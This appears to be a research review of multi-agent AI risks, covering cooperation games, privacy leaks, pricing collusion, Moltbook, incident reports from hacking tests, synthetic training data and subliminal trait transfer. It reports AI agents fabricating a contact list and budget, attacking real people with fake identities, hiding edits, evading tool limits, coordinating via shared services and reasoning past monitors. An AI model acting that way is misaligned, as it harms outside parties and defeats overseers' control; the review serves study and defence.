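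Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested users would have preserved the reserve if they had valued each round at 95 per cent of the one before. So self-interest alone does not explain the failure, and the agents behaved as if they gave the future too little weight. They may also have lacked information. The calculation used the exact rules of the reserve, but the agents never saw how demand compared with the rate of renewal.

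These games differ too much to establish a trend across model generations, and none of them tested the strongest current models. The agents in each group were also copies of one model, although real owners would choose different models.

Willis and colleagues had three models write strategies for the game with the shared pot under either selfish or collective instructions, then simulated 512 users who tended to copy whoever was earning more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total earnings were low. Even if a developer improved how its model responds to collective instructions, users would still have an incentive to choose selfish ones.

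### Secrets that agents pass on

An insurer's agent may need to know that a customer keeps insulin in the fridge, but the repair firm's agent doesn't. Whether sharing a fact breaches privacy depends on who receives it and in what setting, an idea researchers call contextual integrity.

In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) put 2,533 agents on a simulated discussion site for 25 simulated days. Each agent had a private profile of an invented person, with about 97 details on matters such as health, money and work. Roughly 2,500 of the 111,000 posts and replies revealed some of this information. Replies revealed private details 12.8 per cent of the time when they followed another revealing reply, and 1.6 per cent otherwise.

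Priyanshu and colleagues interpret the eightfold difference as social contagion. The topic may explain part of it, since more than 16 per cent of posts in the introductions section revealed private details, compared with under 2 per cent in some technical sections. Two revealing replies in a row may simply mean that both agents were introducing themselves.

In a second experiment, Priyanshu and colleagues placed one agent at a time in a frozen copy of the site, usually after altering the copy to make disclosure look normal. An explicit instruction to keep private information private cut the number of revealing posts from 2,296 to 482 with GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 with GPT-4o. The researchers report a violation rate of 45.3 per cent for OpenAI's models, compared with 19.95 per cent on CIMemories, an earlier test by Mireshghallah and colleagues that uses single requests. The tasks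 differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of being among other agents. Priyanshu and colleagues also used a language model to identify violations, and they advise treating their figures as an upper bound.

The safer design for an operator is to withhold the detail from any agent that doesn't need it. If the agent that talks to repair firms receives only the fridge's model number and the customer's address, it can't reveal the insulin, whatever other agents write to it.

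### What security evaluations leave unverified

A leak in a multi-agent test does not show that the interaction caused it, because a single agent might have leaked the same information. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, found that most evaluations never check this. Of 21 evaluations of failures that could also occur with a single agent, only six made the comparison. Another 36 dealt with failures that need several agents, such as a manipulated vote, and only 12 of those isolated the relationship between the agents that they were studying. (The review covered 44 evaluations, and some belong to both groups.)

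Without this comparison, the insurer cannot tell what to fix. If a single agent leaks just as often, restricting its contacts will achieve little, and the insurer needs to fix the agent itself. The insurer needs to change the connection between agents if the leak appears only when they interact.

The evaluations also provide little evidence about open environments. In 42 of the 44, the same agents took part from start to finish, and the other two allowed only limited additions under one administrator. So none of them tested what happens when an unknown company's agent joins, gains trust and later loses it. Yang and colleagues add that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention. Blocking a faulty agent does not correct the files it has changed or withdraw the permissions it has passed on.

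### What a regulator or platform could infer

Fish and colleagues think their pricing results matter in practice because a general-purpose model doesn't need the long, costly training that made older pricing algorithms hard to adopt. They note that several airlines, including Delta, and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu already use generative AI in pricing. Other sellers may have good reason to follow, since a language-model agent in one of Bichler and colleagues' set-ups earned 71 to 72 per cent of the combined profit against each of four standard learning algorithms, mainly by undercutting them. In Fish and colleagues' market, prices stayed high even when demand changed randomly, the products were unequal or the two sellers had different instructions.

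Keppo and colleagues doubt that such results carry over to markets where sellers differ more. They also note that companies started using language models for pricing too recently to provide field data at scale. Much of the disagreement is about how similar real sellers will be. The experiments with matched agents are a reasonable guide if sellers buy the same pricing software and see the same data, but prices may stay close to the competitive level if their methods and data differ.

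The available field evidence is about pricing algorithms in general. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. This fits the view that similarity matters, but it does not show what language models would do.

A regulator can already conclude from the simulations that innocent instructions are not evidence of competitive prices. The model's own assurance isn't evidence either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no. Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice similarly told companies in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

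The regulator could not use the same experiments to prove that a real market is overpriced. Fish and colleagues knew the competitive price was 1.47 because they had written the formula for demand and set the firms' costs. In a real market, an investigator has to estimate both, and a price that looks too high may reflect a cost that the estimate left out. The 22 per cent increase also changes with the number of sellers and what they can see, so it is not an estimate of what customers would overpay elsewhere.

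A platform has better options because it controls part of the market. It could hide competitors' past prices from sellers' agents in randomly chosen product categories, then compare prices there with those in the other categories. It could test simultaneous delivery of proposals in the same way. The simulations suggest which features to vary first, and trials would measure their effect on real customers. But the results might not last, because sellers can change their models or settings without telling the platform.

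## Observation of agents in use: platforms, incidents and surveys of practice

Experimenters choose their agents, write the rules and know what a good outcome would look like, whereas nobody has that control over agents in use. Observation can therefore reveal failures that no experimenter thought to stage, but it seldom establishes what caused them or how often they occur. Most observations so far come from one public website, a small public experiment, accidents during safety tests, and what companies disclose about their own agents.

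### Moltbook

Moltbook, launched in late January 2026, is a discussion site where only AI agents can post, comment and vote. People can read it but take part only through an agent. The agents belong to many owners who have no contract with each other, so the site is close to the open environments that Reid and colleagues describe.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains how agents come to use Moltbook. An owner installs OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that runs continuously on the owner's computer, and adds a text file of instructions from Moltbook. Every 30 minutes, a scheduler starts the agent, which downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it. The agent reads the feed and may comment or post something new.

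The researchers collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days and found very little conversation. On the site, 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to a thread they had started, whereas on Reddit, a similar site for people, authors take part in roughly 30 to 40 per cent of their own threads. Only 3.3 per cent of interactions went both ways, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. According to a classifier, 64.6 per cent of comments had no argumentative link to the posts they answered.

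Two other groups saw the same pattern earlier. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covers the first nine days and reports that 4.1 per cent of interacting pairs replied to each other and that no thread went more than four levels deep. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses data from about five days after launch and also reports a sparse network with a few prominent hubs.

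These figures depend on how much of the site the researchers collected. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes the gaps in the public archive that Zhang and colleagues used. A later release included at least one comment for only 23.8 per cent of the posts that had received any. Missing comments make agents look less responsive than they are. Suppose that 30 of every 100 interacting pairs exchange one comment each way, that the other 70 pairs involve a single comment, and that a collector captures a random quarter of all comments. The collector has a one in 16 chance of capturing both comments in an exchange, so it finds about 1.9 two-way pairs among the roughly 30.6 pairs from which it captures at least one comment. Reciprocity then appears to be about 6 per cent instead of 30.

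Zhang and colleagues' figure may therefore be much too low. Zerhoudi and colleagues' 3.3 per cent is harder to attribute to missing comments, because they gathered more than five times as many comments as the archive did, in about half the time, and collected 7,243 of the busiest threads again in full. They still missed some nested replies in other threads.

Using 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files, the researchers identified six changes and compared the agents' activity before and after. Limits on posting took effect at once. The most useful finding for an operator is that advice such as "upvote good posts" had no visible effect until it became a step in the checklist. After a redesign of the checklist at the start of March, posts per day halved. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as fading public interest, but those causes are unlikely to have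 kept coinciding with edits to a file.

More than 100,000 agents with different owners therefore took instructions from the same server. Anyone who controlled that server, or broke into it, could have changed them all within half an hour. If the insurer let its agent load such a file from a claims platform, the agent could change after every test without anyone at the company modifying it.

### How many agents, and who ran them

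Moltbook had 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February, according to Li and colleagues, but the archive contains posts from only 175,886 agents over 78 days, about 7 per cent of that number. The true count of active agents is somewhat higher, because the archive includes fewer than a tenth of the posts from the busiest day. Registering took a single request to the server with no password, so the registration count is a poor measure of how many agents were running.

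Some participants also used more than one name. Zhang and colleagues looked for accounts with numbered variants of one name, duplicate posts or closely matching hours of activity, and found such signs in 3,734 agents, or 13.7 per cent. One operation posted the same cryptocurrency text 2,411 times under 136 names. These checks would miss an owner who chose varied names and wrote varied prompts, and might wrongly link two strangers who used the same popular template, so the real share could be higher or lower.

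The agents were also busiest during North American and European working hours. Zhang and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that people were operating most of them interactively. The pattern could also arise because OpenClaw runs on people's own computers, which many people switch off at night. The speed of replies doesn't show whether people were operating the agents either. The median post in the early data received its first comment after 16 seconds, but if just 1,000 agents each check the site every 30 minutes at random times, one arrives every 1.8 seconds on average.

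The data show that people and the platform influenced when the agents posted and what they did, but not how many posts a person dictated. That missing number matters when judging the report by Zhang and colleagues that agents on Moltbook "spontaneously" developed governance, economies and religion, including a faith with a lobster god. Their evidence is keyword counts, and an owner's joke, an imitation of training data and a real shared practice would all produce the same keywords. In addition, 47.3 per cent of the communities on the site went quiet within an hour of their creation.

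### How much of the content was dangerous

Estimates of risky content on Moltbook differ by a factor of 80, mostly because researchers counted different things. One study in the table, by Manik and Wang and cited by Li and colleagues, covers posts that urge the reader to do something. Prompt injection is text written to make an agent that reads it follow the writer's instructions.

| What the researchers counted | Share | Source |
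|---|---|---|
| Posts matching known patterns of prompt injection | 0.35% of posts | Gautam and colleagues |
| Seven kinds of attack, including deception and prompt injection | about 4% of all content | Zhang and colleagues |
| Language urging an action | 18.4% of posts | Manik and Wang |
| Any theme related to safety | 28.7% of posts | Zhang and colleagues |

The last two rows include much harmless material, such as advice to install an update or an essay on machine consciousness. The first row is the best guide to deliberate attacks, though it misses any that use new wording. Even at 0.35 per cent, an agent that read 50 random posts on each half-hourly visit would encounter about eight of these attacks a day.

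It is much less clear whether the attacks worked. Zhang and colleagues classed 4.9 per cent of the responses to attack posts as compliant and 7.5 per cent as defensive. But they could see only the comments, so they couldn't tell whether an agent that agreed to run a command actually ran it. They also found that attack posts scored six times higher than others on average, but the scores look unreliable. The top post had 730,718 points, about 27 times the number of agents in the data, and another post described a flaw in the voting system along with code that sent 50 votes at once.

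Leaks are better documented, since a leaked password is harmful as soon as someone posts it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found access keys and login tokens in public posts. Nothing on the site reliably removed or buried these posts, partly because agents hardly ever downvoted anything. Only 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments had received a downvote. The posts may also end up in the training data of later models.

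### An invented list at the AI Village

In the AI Village, four agents ran for two hours a day. Each had its own computer and shared a chat with the others and with visitors. Their goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The village is small enough for its organisers to trace the full history of a 93-person contact list that never existed.

AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* traces the error to o3, which had already reported a budget that did not exist. At o3's request, Claude Sonnet 3.7 created an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", and the agents began trying to recover its contents.

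Each agent kept notes between sessions, and the list ended up in every agent's notes. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline that a language model summarised and that may contain mistakes, o3 even reported digital fingerprints for files that didn't exist. Despite visitors' corrections, Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and came up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk. An organiser also had to correct a related claim about lost sign-ups, telling the agents that one of them had probably hallucinated it and that all of them had then recorded it in memory.

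The four-day search took up to eight hours of running time per agent, or up to 32 hours in total. There was no further damage, and 23 people attended the event in a San Francisco park.

Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #4* quotes the team behind the Village, which blamed "sycophantic agreement". That may be right, but in the same project Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed an image for the story to all the other agents, and they ignored it. The organisers say they are still exploring why some information enters the agents' common memory and some doesn't. With one case and no comparison, nobody can tell whether the file, the notes or the chat was the main reason the error persisted. A rule that an agent must open a file before citing it would have helped, whichever it was.

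### Tests that reached real people

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, on 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute had been running a hacking exercise in which an agent has to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. In 10 of the 122 runs, which used seven models, agents had taken 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

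In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and the institute has found no evidence of resulting harm.

The institute had sealed the exercise off from its own systems, and the agents did not breach that barrier. But it did not protect anyone outside the institute, because staff had deliberately left the internet open so that agents could download tools. Staff had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the task had no permitted solution, although agents acted the same way in some runs where a permitted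 solution existed.

The activity began on 25 July, but staff did not receive an alert until three days later. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had built a monitor for the exercise itself. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

Incidents rarely come with a rate, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21 per cent. Those runs involved a hard hacking task with open internet access and no filters, and the institute says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The runs were also not independent. The institute had set them up as separate tests of single agents, but some became a multi-agent system through GitHub. One agent left public messages there that offered to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise and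 explained how to reuse the accounts it had made. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left.

The cases Anthropic disclosed in October were milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing a token or fee that protected data, and using link-shortening services to evade a limit on the model's own tool. Some involved US federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic describes the impact as minimal. It withheld the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, which is reasonable but prevents outsiders from checking that description.

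One case did become public in detail. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) recounts that on 18 July the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false tip through a web page about an unsolved murder, during a task that involved inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the instructions had forbidden logging in, entering personal data and making purchases but "did not rule out form submissions". The police system marked the tip as spam. The incident was publicly disclosed nearly 12 weeks later, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has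 since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

A list of forbidden actions, like a list of hazards, covers only what somebody thought of. An insurer could instead list the few sites and forms its agent may use and have ordinary software block the rest.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

Most of these incidents involved one agent at a time. Anthropic says this of four earlier break-ins by Claude models during hacking tests, in which it found no attempt to coordinate with other agents. The clearest exception happened at OpenAI.

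OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were meant to work separately on different tasks, without internet access. All of them could reach an internal service for installing software. In May an agent left a note there asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and replied, and the service became a message board where they shared answers and ways to get online. In July the agents used what they had shared to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and then into more of OpenAI's own systems.

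Each agent worked on an assigned task, but the group did things that no one had expected from any single run. One agent stopped because the attack seemed unauthorised. Another posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued. Some agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but they did not prevent the intrusion.

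An internal OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, weeks before the 19 July security alert that led to the discovery. After the agents' traffic brought the service down in early July, security staff rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the board. The tests resumed without the people in charge knowing that a board had existed, and agents had set up a new one by 8 July. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

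Impossible tasks seem to have contributed to the incident. The test included 898 tasks, of which 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The conditions also differed greatly from normal use. When OpenAI later added the instructions and software that surround its public product, the tendency to attack infrastructure in a similar test fell, with the largest reduction exceeding a factor of 100. The incident is good evidence that separate agents can link up through a shared service, but it gives little indication of how often customers' agents do so.

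### Why counts of incidents mislead

The number of published incidents is the product of three quantities:

reports = failures × share noticed × share disclosed.

Forty incident reports could mean 100 failures, if organisations notice half of them and disclose 80 per cent of those they notice, or 4,000 failures, if they notice a tenth and disclose a tenth of those. An increase in reports from one year to the next could mean that agents have become more dangerous or that organisations have begun to look harder for failures. Databases that collect published incidents have the same problem.

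The number of break-ins Anthropic found depended on which records it searched. The company first scanned about 141,000 records of test runs and found three of the four break-ins. It had overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access, and a case from January came to light only in August. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The first three incidents comprised six runs and the fourth added one, so the rate was about one in 23,500 records for the first search and one in 69 million for the second. Neither rate is useful to an operator, because most of the records came from agents that had no hacking task or no internet access.

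The first explanation of an incident may also be revised. In July, Anthropic attributed the break-ins mainly to operational mistakes, because the models' written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. By September it had re-run parts of the records with altered evidence and concluded that the reasoning was biased towards continuing. It acknowledged that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own words. The same reasoning would also have caused one of its new monitors, an AI system, to miss the most serious case.

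Published incident reports leave out most contained failures. If a fixed record stops a booking because the departure airport is missing, nobody reports an incident. An operator could learn from these near misses how often a control has to work and how bad it would be to remove it. The insurer can count them itself by logging every rejected handoff and every payment that staff overturn. It should also log the total number of claims, because public reports lack such a denominator.

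### What developers disclose and companies connect

Surveys avoid some of the selection bias in accident reports because they start from a list of products or companies. The AI Agent Index, a survey by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, records what developers publish about some 30 deployed agent systems. Its main result, as Gautam and colleagues summarise it, is that documentation of safety tests and safeguards is much less mature than reporting on what the agents can do. A developer that publishes nothing may still have tested thoroughly, but an insurer choosing a supplier can't build an assurance case on tests it hasn't seen.

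Reid and colleagues reported in mid-2026 that companies rarely connect agents by design. They based this on direct consultations, for which their report thanks ten people. Ten people are enough to learn how some organisations work, but too few to estimate what share of all companies connect agents this way. People who advise on a government framework for agent risk also probably work for more careful organisations than average.

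The finding also concerns connections that a company designed, which the agents at OpenAI and in the British test did not have. An organisation could truthfully report that it runs 20 separate agents while all 20 write to the same customer files or install software from the same server. Asking in a survey which files, accounts and services the agents share would reveal more multi-agent systems than asking which agents exchange messages.

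### Where the field and the laboratory differ

The field cases support the experiments on conformity. In Qu and colleagues' experiments, models often gave up correct answers when fictitious peers disagreed. Real agents at the AI Village and at OpenAI built on each other's unsupported claims, and corrections or objections did not reliably stop them. One objection did work at OpenAI, when an agent asked the group whether to email a dataset's owner and another agent rejected the plan.

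The July outage was a real counterpart to the games in which agents exhaust a common resource, because many agents had overloaded a service they all needed. Later, one agent complained on the message board that others were blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause. Those agents could communicate, as the players in some of the games could, but they still got in each other's way.

Moltbook resembles the experiments less closely. On Priyanshu and colleagues' simulated discussion site, replies revealed private details far more often when they followed another revealing reply. This pattern requires replies to replies, and 85.6 per cent of conversations on Moltbook had none. The simulated agents had detailed personal profiles, whereas Moltbook's agents mostly worked through a checklist and, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues, kept no memory between sessions. Leaks might therefore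 spread less on a site like Moltbook than in the simulation. If owners begin to give their agents lasting memory, the simulation could come to match such sites more closely.

Evidence from use conflicts most sharply with tests before release. Anthropic says its checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the break-ins because it had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since recreated that situation in an experiment, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. But the newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time, so the experiment can't show what they would do on the real internet.

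## Experiments on training models with generated data

Experiments can measure how Moltbook posts or closed insurance claims affect the next model trained on them, because researchers know where the data came from and can train a second copy of the same model on different data for comparison. Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on a smaller set of examples.

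### How developers make agent data

Developers also generate agent data on purpose, because records of real people working with tool-using agents are scarce. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) outlines the usual method. One model invents a task, a set of tools and a correct answer, a second model attempts the task, and a check discards the runs that fail.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model on about 85,000 agent tasks. Roughly 50,000 involved searching the web and 25,000 involved repairing software, both with real tools. Another 4,417 took place in 1,827 environments that an agent had built.

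To build an environment for planning trips, for example, the agent first collected information about hotels, restaurants and attractions and stored it in a database. It then wrote tools, such as a function that lists the hotels in a city. Next it proposed a simple task and wrote one program to solve it and another to check the solution. If the check rejected the solution, the agent rewrote either program until they agreed. It then made the task harder and repeated the process. One finished task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel or restaurant, with a second-day spending limit that depends on the hotel's price. Finding such a plan takes a long search, but a program can easily check one.

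DeepSeek then used these tasks for reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that score well more likely. It kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This removes impossible tasks along with some very hard ones, since a task that the model solves 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of being kept (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But the filter can't identify a faulty check. If an insurer generated practice claims in this way and the agent left the excess out of both the solution and the check, the two programs would agree, and the next model would learn from every example to overpay.

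The search tasks have a similar weakness. DeepSeek kept a question only if a verification agent confirmed the reference answer and judged every answer from several other agents to be wrong. This selects hard questions, but a mistaken reference answer would also make correct answers look wrong, so the method relies on the verification agent to notice the mistake. A later report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes an additional inspection agent that looks for factual errors, mismatches between a task and its check, and ways to cheat.

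The generated tasks were difficult. On a sample of 50, an earlier DeepSeek model succeeded 12 per cent of the time on a first attempt and GPT-5 succeeded 62 per cent of the time. Training only on the generated tasks improved results on three outside benchmarks, while training only on search and programming did not. This is good evidence that generated data can teach skills that carry over to unfamiliar tools, but weaker evidence that those skills carry over to real customers. One of the benchmarks, Tau2-Bench, has an agent serve simulated customers, and DeepSeek's own model played the customer in the company's main tests. Momha (2025) warns in *The Synthetic Mirror* that agents may learn strategies that work in a simulation and fail outside it, but the paper has no experiments that measure how much performance drops.

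Other developers also simulate the user during training. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline in which simulated users reveal what they want a little at a time. The pipeline produced 161,608 examples of about 8,000 tokens each, and a model trained on these examples alone, without reinforcement learning, scored 60 on Tau2-Bench. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes invented people with their own email, calendars and documents, and tasks that last several simulated days.

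The filter for Muse Glimmer removes runs that fail, repeat others, make no sense, or break the "fourth wall" by referring to the simulation. Removing the last kind could make later counts of such references less informative, because a model trained on runs without them might make fewer even if it recognises tests just as often.

### Model collapse

When each model learns from the output of the one before, small errors can build up and reduce variety and accuracy. Researchers call this model collapse, and a simple calculation shows how it works.

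Suppose the insurer has 100 real claims with an average of A$250 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of A$50. It fits a normal distribution, or bell curve, to these claims, discards them and draws 100 artificial claims from the curve. It then fits a new curve to the artificial claims, discards those too, and repeats the process.

The fitted variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, is the average squared distance of the claims from their own average. Because that average sits in the middle of the particular claims drawn, the distances come out slightly too small. For n claims,

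expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance.

With 100 claims, the expected variance shrinks by 1 per cent a generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of its original value, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about A$30. If the average were still A$250, claims above A$350 would have fallen from one in 44 to about one in 2,000. The final set would give an assessment agent almost no large claims to learn from. The average also drifts, typically by about A$40.

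Most repetitions of this experiment would end below the expected 37 per cent, because a few that keep much more of the variance raise the average. In half of them, the variance would fall below about 13 per cent of the original. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the bias in the formula and keeps the expected variance constant. Even then, the variance would fall below about 36 per cent of the original in half the repetitions, because random losses and gains multiply and the losses outweigh the gains in a typical run.

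Shumailov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used its output to train the next generation and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much smaller when 10 per cent of each generation's training data came from the original text. The insurer would benefit similarly from including ten new real claims in every set of 100, since the expected variance would then settle at about 95 per cent of the true value.

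Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They studied adding each generation's output to all the data collected so far. They proved that for linear regression, a simple statistical model, the error stays below a fixed limit no matter how many generations follow. Their experiments with language models, images and molecules also showed no runaway loss.

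The same happens in the insurer example. If the insurer keeps all its claims, the second fit uses 200 and the third uses 300, so each new batch has less influence. The expected variance falls by 1 per cent, then by a quarter of 1 per cent, then by a ninth of 1 per cent, and so on. These losses add up to only about 1.6 per cent, even though one claim in 100 is real by the hundredth generation.

Later work supports both sides. Dohmatob and colleagues proved in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), again for regression, that a model can stop improving as its training set grows even when only 1 per cent of the data is synthetic. Kazdan and colleagues found in *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024) that when each model trains on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data, performance declines more than when it trains on all the data, but then levels off.

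Much of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. The insurer's 10,000 accumulated claims don't lead to a runaway loss, but they contain no more information about real customers than the first 100 did. The average of those 100 real claims would typically be off by A$5, and the average of the 10,000 accumulated claims by about A$6.40. The average of 10,000 real claims would be off by only 50 cents. An insurer that counted its artificial claims as evidence would therefore be far too confident.

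DeepSeek's generated tasks partly avoid this problem because some of the information comes from outside the model. A software repair has to pass real tests, and a trip plan has to meet its stated limits. These checks can make generated data better than the average output of the model that produced it, but they don't guarantee variety, since a filter that keeps only successful runs can still discard unusual ones.

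### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Varied, accurate data can still change a model in ways nobody intended. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can acquire another model's preferences from data that seems unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In the main experiment, researchers instructed a copy of GPT-4.1, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned another copy, the student, on the filtered numbers and then asked it for its favourite animal. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent when the teacher had no favourite. Students also picked up the preference from computer code.

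A teacher model that gave harmful answers also passed that tendency to its student through numbers. The researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that some meaningful hints had survived the filter. Cloud answered that even the model that had generated the numbers did no better than chance at picking out the ones linked to a trait.

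The theoretical explanation is that a model uses the same weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) for many tasks. For example, a model might have only two weights, u and v, both starting at zero. Its output on the number task is u + v, and its preference for owls is v. Training the teacher to like owls raises v to 1, which also raises its output on the number task to 1.

The student starts with both weights at zero and is trained only to produce 1 on the number task. Standard training adjusts each weight according to how much it affects the error. Since u and v affect the error equally, both rise to 0.5, and the student acquires half the teacher's preference for owls, though its training included nothing about animals. In a different model, the preference might depend on a third weight that the number task doesn't use, and the same training would leave that weight at zero.

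Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough training step towards the teacher's output on any task also tends to move the student towards the teacher's other traits. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the proof covers a single step from the shared starting point, while real training takes many steps. The proof also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because the teacher's preference there came from an instruction and its weights never changed.

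Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that instructing a teacher model to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and that a student model trained on numbers the teacher generates learns a similar shift. When they removed this direction from the teacher as it generated the numbers, almost all of the effect disappeared. The direction also helped predict which preferences would transfer. For four of the 16 animals they tried, adding the direction to the model did not make the animal its favourite, and none of those four preferences passed to a student. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why a trait seldom passes between them.

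### Which conditions matter

Replications have confirmed the effect but found that it varies widely. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) found a strong effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker one in Gemma3-4B and almost none in Ministral-8B. In one case, the share of Qwen's answers that named Donald Trump as its favourite politician rose from 0.06 to 78 per cent after training on numbers. But Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after learning from teacher models with a preference for those animals.

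A simple classifier scored 0.53 at separating a trait-carrying teacher's number sequences from ordinary ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a content filter would have had almost nothing to detect.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the model's original weights unchanged. In their experiments, transfer was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

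Trait transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. A Qwen student trained with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers about favourite animals when tested with the same prompt, but in 0.9 per cent when tested with Qwen's usual prompt. This fragility makes accidental transfer less likely, but also makes a transferred trait harder to find. An operator could test a model with one prompt, find nothing wrong, and then bring out the trait by changing the prompt.

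Tang, Anand and Paulo (October 2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that LoRA isn't always necessary for transfer. They observed it after training all the weights of Pythia-160M, a very small model. Nief and colleagues used much larger models, so both results may be right.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student need a common origin. They counted the students whose preference for the chosen animal was stronger than that of any student in a comparison group trained on an unmodified model's numbers.

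| Teacher and student | Students above the whole comparison group | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect therefore does not require a shared base model, but it is much stronger with one. The gains between different Pythia models were often largest after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so they may be smaller in ordinary use.

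Results differed with a second method, in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, rather than from the teacher's finished text. Preferences then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and students from the teacher's own base model had no consistent advantage. The text didn't mention animals, but the teacher's probabilities still covered animal words. In a version that used only the teacher's most likely words, leaving out the animal names sharply reduced the transfer. A filter that reads only the text would miss preferences passed through the probabilities.

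Passing a content filter is therefore not enough to show that generated data is safe. Safety also depends on which model produced the data, what instructions or training that model had received, which base model the student started from, and how the student learned. Testing the teacher helps, but Tang and colleagues found that teachers with about the same preference could pass on very different amounts of it, depending on where the preference appeared in their training documents.

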